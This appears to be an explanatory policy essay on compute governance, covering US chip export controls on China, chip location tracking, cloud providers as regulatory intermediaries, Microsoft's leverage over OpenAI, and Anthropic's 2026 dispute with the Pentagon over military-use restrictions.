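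In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed export controls on more chipmaking tools and on high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers and capped the computing power that companies could send to most countries in the middle tier. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) shows that the rule also covered the unpublished weights of certain AI models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

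The US government has repeatedly changed its rules on selling chips to China. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). In August it approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip on condition that it received 15% of the proceeds. Chinese officials then raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia had made for China. In September the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. By mid-November it had suspended that extension for a year (BIS, 2025).

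On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, for a 25% payment to the government. Under a rule effective from 15 January 2026, BIS began judging each application separately, whereas it had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales. The government collects its payment as a 25% import tariff when Nvidia ships the chips from Taiwan, where they are made, to the United States for testing before they go to China.

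The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) casts doubt on whether the government can lawfully charge companies for export licences. The export control statute forbids fees in connection with licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The companies that pay are best placed to enforce these limits, but they depend on the government for permission to trade. They have little reason to sue, since the government could respond to a defeat in court by refusing the licences.

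### Rented chips and the rules of late 2026

For years Chinese companies could get around the controls without smuggling chips. A developer in Shanghai, for example, could rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

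BIS changed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The same limit applies to companies from Macau and a group of other countries that includes Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. OpenAI had access to well over two thousand times that much compute at the end of 2025.

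The rule also applies after the chips are sold. A foreign data centre that starts serving a Chinese company above the limit needs a licence, even if its chips arrived legally years earlier. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Exporters must keep records of how each data centre checks who owns its customers. If a data centre cannot or will not tell them enough, they must resolve the matter before shipping.

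BIS now also requires licences for covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file monthly reports. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS, which had eased controls on the United Arab Emirates in July, also restricted shipments there, except those involving approved parties.

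The remote-access rule may not survive a challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rented computing. BIS issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, although Congress had not passed the bill.

Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills tightening export controls to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking tools and, if negotiation failed, extend American controls to their companies.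 The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. None was law yet, and *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the White House had worked on the bills' wording without endorsing them.

A year earlier Nvidia had defeated a similar proposal, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips over buyers in China. With White House support, Nvidia led the lobbying that got the proposal removed from the 2025 defence act. Nvidia dominated chip design in both years, so that dominance can't explain why it won in 2025 and was losing in 2026. Its political position had changed, though. In November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days in a scandal involving a Singapore-based customer that US officials were investigating for export violations, and Congress was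 already alarmed by a strong new Chinese model.

The comparison favours the capture account, since a company can lose influence over lawmakers much faster than it can lose market share. It also shows that this influence is limited, because Nvidia argued against the controls for years and still gave up most of the Chinese market when the government told it to. By November 2026 it had stopped selling even the H200s it had licences for.

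### The effect on Chinese developers

The best direct evidence of a shortage comes from remarks to investors by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, which leaked in July 2026. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, Liang told the investors that training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, and that the company was able to supply just 16,000, or 8% of that number. Huawei expected to make about 750,000 in 2026 to supply all of China's AI companies, so DeepSeek alone wanted more than a quarter of the year's output. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years.

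Liang's account makes it likely that the controls held DeepSeek back considerably, since without them it could have bought more chips from Nvidia. He had a reason to blame a supplier, because he was explaining to investors why his company was behind. But he was speaking privately and gave specific numbers, and admitting that the shortage would not end soon could have discouraged people whose money he wanted.

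Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, seems to have gotten around the controls. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that it trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia Blackwell chips that were either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. If he is right, the controls failed in one of the cases where they mattered most. The remedy depends on which route Moonshot used, because checking where chips are located would expose smuggling but not a Chinese company's rental of chips in Thailand.

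The reports on DeepSeek and Moonshot are compatible. Chips were scarce enough to hold back DeepSeek, but enough got past the controls for Moonshot to train a strong model. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of the compute in China, which also suggests that many chips got through while the controls still blocked much of the supply. Moonshot's apparent reliance on Nvidia is evidence that the controls cover chips that are hard to replace, because a developer with good domestic chips would have had less reason to risk using restricted ones. It is harder to estimate how much compute China would have had without controls, because that depends on what Beijing would have let its companies buy.

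Critics argue that the controls are self-defeating because they push China to build its own chip industry. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance while making limited progress towards their goals. If China succeeds, the United States will permanently lose this chokepoint. However, China adopted a plan to lead every part of the industry by 2030 in 2014, long before the controls. Its lack of enthusiasm for the H20 also suggests that selling it more chips would not necessarily keep it dependent.

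Transformer accepts that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking but argues that timing matters more. If AI systems can soon do much of the work of AI research, a lead of a few years could become permanent. If progress is slower, the United States may have gained a short delay but made its competitor stronger. People often disagree about the controls because they disagree about how soon very powerful AI will arrive.

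Controls on chipmaking tools weaken the critics' argument somewhat. A ban on chips alone gives Huawei many customers, but Huawei can't supply them without factories, which need tools and memory. In testimony to a House committee, McGuire (2025) argued for restricting these tools across all of China, because lists of named companies can't keep up with new factories and complicated ownership.

### Denying chips and setting conditions

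Export controls can keep a developer from building a model, but by themselves they neither require it to test the models it does build nor restrict their release and use. DeepSeek could train a smaller model on its 16,000 Huawei chips and publish the weights without any testing. The US government might object to the chips, but its objection would be the same however carefully DeepSeek tested the model. The Congressional Research Service reports that in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of US controls, and warned that using them would also be a violation.

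The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters of H200 chips to certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers and that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. Buyers must screen their own remote users. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, but only to confirm their technical capabilities. None of the conditions in the agency's summary concerns how a buyer tests its AI models or protects their weights.

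The 25% payment that the US government obtained for the H200 shows that it can attach terms to a sale, and it could ask for safety terms too. Those would be harder to get. The buyer has to want the chips enough to accept the terms, and the Chinese government's reaction to the H20 shows that it may not. The US government would also have to check whether the buyer was complying, which it doesn't have to do when it refuses a sale.

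The remote-access rule is a small step in this direction, because it makes continued use of a chip depend on who is using it and, in one case, for what purpose. A data centre can apply for an exemption if its Chinese customer uses the chips only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products to shoppers. BIS could in principle write a similar exemption for developers that submit to safety tests.

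### Chips that report their location or use

Conditions would be easier to enforce if the chips supplied some of the evidence. Location is the simplest to check. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The chip also needs a secret key to prove its identity, or another machine could reply in its place.

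In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

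Nvidia's later actions support him. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates where chips are from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). It covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but the company has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Even if each of those chips were as fast as four H100s, they would make up only about 2% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

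The Chip Security Act may allow checks that chip owners can evade. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, read the version that a House committee passed in March and found that it would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections, and give it up to a year to impose one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Signals from the chips would be harder to evade, but the bill would not require the department to use them.

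Location checks would make export controls more effective but would give regulators no information about a developer's models. Sastry and colleagues discuss mechanisms that could do more. Physical limits on how many chips can work together would let a customer run models but not train the largest ones. Regulators could disable chips remotely. Multiparty control would require several parties to approve a large training run, and they might demand test results first. These mechanisms could stop a developer, but people would still have to test the model and judge the results. They would also constrain training better than use, because a developer could move a trained model's weights to older or Chinese chips without these features.

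In August 2025, Nvidia opposed remote shutdown, arguing that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but the security risk is real. Foreign buyers also worry that Washington could switch off their data centres in a dispute unrelated to safety. Giving the US government more control over chips after they are sold would also give China more reason to buy from Huawei once Huawei can make enough.

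## Cloud providers and the AI developers that rent from them

A cloud company can restrict a developer's compute faster than export controls can, because it can switch off chips the developer is already using, while export controls can only block new ones. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so if owning compute gives anyone power over how developers behave, their suppliers should have it. People often cite the November 2023 fight over OpenAI's leadership as proof that suppliers have this power, because Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's compute, backed the side that won.

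### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

At the time, a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and the non-profit's board could dismiss the chief executive. The board's six members were chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three people who did not work at the company (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo). Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no right to appoint a director.

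Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later examined the companies' internal documents from this period. According to its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the board dismissed Altman on 17 November and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. On the evening of 19 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research laboratory. The next day, a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a public letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On 21 November, Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any of them who wanted to join, and that evening OpenAI announced Altman's return. Toner and McCauley left the board.

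Sutskever had taken part in the dismissal, but Fortune (2023) reported that he also signed the letter and said he deeply regretted what he had done. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The episode is still relevant to safety rules, because directors who can't dismiss a chief executive they distrust would probably also struggle to stop him from releasing a model.

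### Compute, money, licences and labour

Nothing in the CMA's published account suggests that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's compute that November. Microsoft barely communicated with the board and dealt mostly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI. The employees did threaten to withhold their work, which the company needed.

Microsoft's chips made that threat more believable, because employees who left would need an enormous amount of compute to continue their research, and Microsoft had it. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, so the employees could probably have gone on using much of the technology they had built. The licence was exclusive, apart from the rights OpenAI kept for itself and an exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work. A rich company with neither the chips nor the licence could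 have offered the employees salaries, but they would have had to start again.

Money also mattered, because many employees owned stakes in OpenAI that they could lose by leaving. The morning after Altman's dismissal, Microsoft set up a subsidiary to take over the stakes of anyone who followed him, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. One of OpenAI's co-founders put the cost at about $25 billion. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged in court in 2026 that he had offered up to $29 billion. Both sums are about twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by then.

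Nadella was testifying in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, had brought over the company's move towards profit. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He said he had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a competitor or joining Google or Musk's own AI company, Courthouse News reported. If so, Microsoft could have accepted the two men either returning to OpenAI or working for Microsoft.

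Toner testified in the same trial that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us", according to California Insider. She said it made the employees' threat much more credible and gave Altman more leverage. She lost the dispute and was speaking more than two years later, but she was one of the people the threat was meant to persuade. Her testimony fits the CMA's conclusion that Microsoft influenced events but did not drive them. The CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

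Microsoft may have had more say over the new board than the CMA believed. The CMA found that Altman had passed on Microsoft's views about possible directors but that Microsoft's role was not decisive. In court, Nadella acknowledged internal communications in which he vetoed some candidates and approved others. He had no legal right to a veto, so his views counted only to the extent that the people choosing the board accepted them.

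The episode is evidence against the view that formal authority settles who controls a developer. The board acted within its powers and no court overruled it, but it had to give way in less than a week. The episode only partly supports the materialist account. Microsoft's chips and money helped the winning side, but the pressure came from employees, who owned no data centres. If they had supported the board, Microsoft would have had to threaten OpenAI's compute to get Altman back, which would have put its own investment at risk.

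### What Microsoft could make OpenAI do

The CMA investigated because it suspected that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI during the crisis. British merger law distinguishes material influence over a company's policy from de facto control, which is the ability to determine that policy. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence but not control.

Some of that influence came from compute. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier, and the CMA found that this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. The arrangement had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a project with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's, and the project did not go ahead. But OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers, and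 it decided for itself which models to develop and what research to pursue.

The CMA redacted many details as confidential, but the examples it published concern whom OpenAI sold to and worked with. None concerns how OpenAI tested its models or when it considered them safe to release. Because Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its own products and shared in the revenue, it had good reason to use its leverage against competitors but little reason to slow OpenAI down.

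OpenAI gave the CMA different accounts of its dependence on Microsoft. At first OpenAI denied that Microsoft could materially influence it. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. The two companies announced looser terms four months later, so OpenAI may have had a reason in September to emphasise its dependence.

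### How OpenAI came to depend less on Microsoft

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and in January 2023 it invested another $10 billion. For most of this period OpenAI had to run everything on Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

OpenAI's demand for compute grew so fast that OpenAI and Microsoft had to revise their arrangement. Under terms announced in January 2025, Microsoft got a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX that planned to invest $100 billion at first. Microsoft kept its exclusive right to host OpenAI's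 API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their software. OpenAI had also found other funding, raising $6.6 billion from investors in October 2024 and arranging a $4.4 billion credit line with banks.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit kept its oversight and Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27% in the for-profit company, worth about $135 billion, People Matters reported. This stake gives Microsoft a strong reason not to withhold its chips from OpenAI. If a safety dispute cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft would lose about $13.5 billion on paper, plus any cloud payments OpenAI stopped making.

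In April 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published, OpenAI can serve all its products from any cloud. Its products still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds before the new agreement (Foley, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, 2026). According to Index.vn, the agreement also removed the risk that Microsoft would sue over the Amazon deal.

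Microsoft's compute was therefore hard for OpenAI to replace in 2023 but much easier by 2026. Microsoft would have had its best chance to impose a safety rule on OpenAI while it was the only supplier. OpenAI still depends on large data-centre companies as a group, so a rule that all of them applied could be as hard to escape as Microsoft's terms once were. The companies would need a law or an agreement among themselves to all apply the same rule.

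### Anthropic's suppliers and Musk's condition

Anthropic has long split its computing between Amazon and Google, which have both invested in it. In May 2026 it also rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX was an unlikely supplier because it had acquired xAI, which develops the competing chatbot Grok. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), the data centre gave Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity. Anthropic needed the extra capacity because it had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter.

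SpaceX could spare the chips because xAI had moved its training to a newer data centre, Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware reported in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* that Colossus 1's mix of chip types also made it poorly suited to training, though it could still run finished models.

Musk then said publicly that SpaceX could take the chips back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Fortune (2026) noted that the press release did not include this condition, and Euronews (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed whether the contract did, so it may not be legally binding. It is still the closest thing to a published safety clause in any of these deals.

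Even if the contract contains the condition, it would make a poor safety rule. Musk gave no test for harm, so a developer can't tell what it would have to change to comply. He also named nobody to judge harm, and Willison assumes that Musk would decide for himself. Musk's company would gain if Anthropic ran short of compute. The company's own safety record is also poor. Euronews reports that earlier in 2026 Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, along with images of minors.

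SpaceX may not need a safety clause to get its chips back. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk later said the lease would last 180 days, after which either side could apparently end it with 90 days' notice. Analysts had assumed a 36-month commitment. A supplier with a short lease can make demands about safety or anything else at every renewal, without proving that the customer did something wrong.

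Losing Colossus 1 would hurt Anthropic but probably wouldn't stop it from operating. If each of the site's 220,000 chips is as fast as one H100, they equal about 18% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic would have to limit its customers' use for a while, as it did before the deal, and look for capacity elsewhere.

### Four roles for cloud providers

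Suppliers have so far used their leverage mostly for commercial purposes, but a government could require them to use it for safety. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for cloud providers as intermediaries between regulators and developers, much as banks act as intermediaries in fighting money laundering.

As securers, providers would protect model weights and other valuable files from theft. Heim and colleagues think that careful providers and customers can already keep out most opportunistic attackers, but not government-backed hackers. As record keepers, providers would store information about who rented large amounts of compute and for how long, so that investigators could trace a model after an accident. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether customers used the chips as declared. As enforcers, they would limit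 or refuse compute to developers that broke the rules.

If a law required developers to notify the government before a very large training run, a cloud provider could ask for proof of notification before renting them the chips. If a developer said it was training several small models, which the law did not cover, the provider could check whether the pattern of use matched that claim. If it didn't, the provider could report the discrepancy to the regulator, which would investigate.

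A legal duty would also help with the problem that Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI illustrates. A provider that imposes a safety rule on its own risks losing the customer to a less demanding competitor. If every provider has to apply the same rule, the customer can't avoid it by switching to another provider in the same country. The proposal therefore relies on the law to give providers a reason to cut off a developer, and on their ownership of the chips to make that possible.

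### What a provider can infer without reading customer data

Cloud providers normally can't look at a customer's code or data without permission, and customers would not trust them if they could. But they collect a lot of other information to bill customers and keep the machines working.

| What the provider can observe | What it can infer | How a customer could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips rented, and hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Very difficult with one provider |
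| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training or answering users | Change how the program runs, at a cost in efficiency |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | A closer estimate of the computation actually done | The same |
| Code, training data and test results | Which data the developer used and which tests it ran | Nothing to hide, since the provider normally can't see them |

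A cloud provider can estimate a customer's computation from billing records with one multiplication. If the customer rents N chips for t seconds, each capable of P operations per second, and uses a share u of their full speed, it has done N × P × t × u operations. Heim and colleagues use this formula to estimate that about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of full speed would reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run.

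Sixty thousand H100s seems like more than a customer would need to do 10²⁶ operations in a month. Each chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 60,000 would do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ in that time, and about 38,000 would be enough. Few customers rent even 38,000 chips, so a provider could easily pick out the ones worth checking. The total calculated from chips and rental time is only an upper limit on the size of any single run, because a customer could have used the same chips for hundreds of small experiments.

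To tell these cases apart, the provider has to classify the work. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips stay almost constantly busy and exchange data in regular patterns, while little data enters or leaves the data centre. A model that serves the public has to exchange data with users all day. Heim and colleagues cite research in which a program used measurements of such patterns to distinguish AI workloads built on ten different model designs with 95% accuracy. They warn that this accuracy might not carry over to commercial data centres, because the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could lead to many false reports to regulators.

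The patterns also change with training methods. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the good attempts, so the model generates a lot of text during training. Such training can look much more like ordinary use than the training Heim and colleagues describe.

A provider cannot tell from these measurements whether a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities, or whether the model passed. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will help. Some chips have a protected area where a customer can run a program and prove a specific fact about it, such as a test result, without revealing anything else. Nobody had fully validated this for commercial use when they wrote. Until somebody does, providers can help enforce limits on the size of training runs, but they can't do much to enforce rules about testing.

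### Split workloads, foreign clouds and investors

A developer could try to avoid a threshold by dividing a training run among several providers, so that each sees only part of it. Heim and colleagues respond that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips. This argument works well for a model far above the threshold, but it is weak for one just above it because the developer would need only two providers.

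Providers can catch some of these cases by tracking how fast a customer is computing as well as the total. Suppose a developer trains a model at three providers in turn, for 30 days each. It never crosses the threshold at any of them, but each provider can see that the developer rented a cluster large enough to cross it in 90 days, and so has reason to question the developer.

OpenAI and Anthropic now use several cloud providers for ordinary business reasons, so splitting work among providers is no longer suspicious by itself. Providers would have to combine their records to see all the computing work a developer does. Heim and colleagues point out that this would require competitors to share commercially sensitive information, which could raise antitrust problems.

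Developers could also move to clouds in countries without such rules. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar oversight, though this would depend on the sellers keeping their lead in chips. The November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese companies use remotely works similarly, but it is meant to identify those companies, not to check how developers train their models.

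The hardest problem is that many providers do not want to catch their customers breaking safety rules. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly supply their own chips, so no independent provider could have checked about half of the compute that the five largest developers used at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic have outside suppliers, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in these developers and profit when they succeed. Weil notes that Britain's regulator reviewed Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, but out of concern for competition.

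Heim and colleagues recognise that a provider and a developer with shared interests might collude to file false reports. They suggest direct inspections, whistleblower protections, and possibly limits on the partnerships. These measures would help, but they also require the government to build much of the expertise it hoped the providers would supply.

### US rules on identifying cloud customers

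The United States has considered a modest version of this plan since January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The main aim was to stop hackers from renting American servers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI widened the plan to cover foreign companies that resell American cloud services, and to require reports when foreigners train large AI models (Arnold & Porter, 2024).

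In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. Providers and their foreign resellers would have to run customer-identification programmes, similar to banks' checks on new customers. They would also have to report transactions in which a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. According to BIS, the department could restrict access for foreign users who had misused American clouds. Providers would have a year to comply, according to Mondaq.

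The rule is still a proposal. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed it as not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy. In 2026 VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* still described the final rule as unpublished, though VOVE ID sells identity checks and is not a legal authority. Trump removed part of the proposal's basis when he revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. But the proposal also rests on Trump's own 2021 order, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024), so the Commerce Department could probably still finish the part about identifying customers.

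The export rule on remote access has introduced some customer checks, but neither that rule nor the 2024 proposal requires cloud providers to check American developers. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the checks to domestic customers, because an American company could just as well develop a dangerous model. Biden's order required American developers to report their largest training runs, but it gave the government no way to verify those reports through the developers' cloud providers.

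## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use

In 2026 Anthropic tried to use its ownership of Claude to limit what the US military did with the model. The resulting dispute is a test of whether a model's owner can bind a state that wants to use it. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to accept contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon refused, began replacing Claude, and tried to stop its contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

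### The contract and the demand for "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

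Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, which meant Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy.

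Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wanted the ban on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, and a mistake could kill people. Anthropic defended the ban on surveillance by arguing that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

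Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

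Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which would have covered work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said they were "very close".

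### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide what a military may lawfully do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and said those decisions belonged to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". Commanders also need to know that a system will work when they use it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either ban. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander under attack could hardly wait for a supplier's approval, so exceptions on those terms would have been of little use.

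Anthropic replied that it had never claimed a say over particular operations. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. On this view, a company that refuses to provide a service for a purpose it thinks unsafe is only limiting its own actions.

That reply is convincing as long as the military can use another company's model. If Claude were the only model good enough for some task, Anthropic would in practice decide whether the military could do it, and Hegseth's complaint about executives would be much stronger. Substitutes therefore make a refusal easier to justify but less effective.

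The two sides also disagreed about how much to leave to the law. Under a contract that allows only lawful uses, Anthropic's ban mattered only for surveillance that is legal, or that government lawyers consider legal, and the company thought too much surveillance fell into that category. The Pentagon can fairly answer that changing the law is Congress's job. But until Congress changes it, a supplier with Anthropic's doubts has to choose between taking part and refusing.

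### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon could have let its contracts with Anthropic end. Instead, Hegseth used two supply-chain laws, one of which is rarely invoked, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. Section 4713 of title 41, from a 2018 act on federal purchasing, gives similar powers but defines the risk more broadly. On 9 March Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation before Lin in San Francisco and the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

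The two courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, and the section 3252 designation while she considered the case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI while the United States was at war with Iran to spare one company a financial loss.

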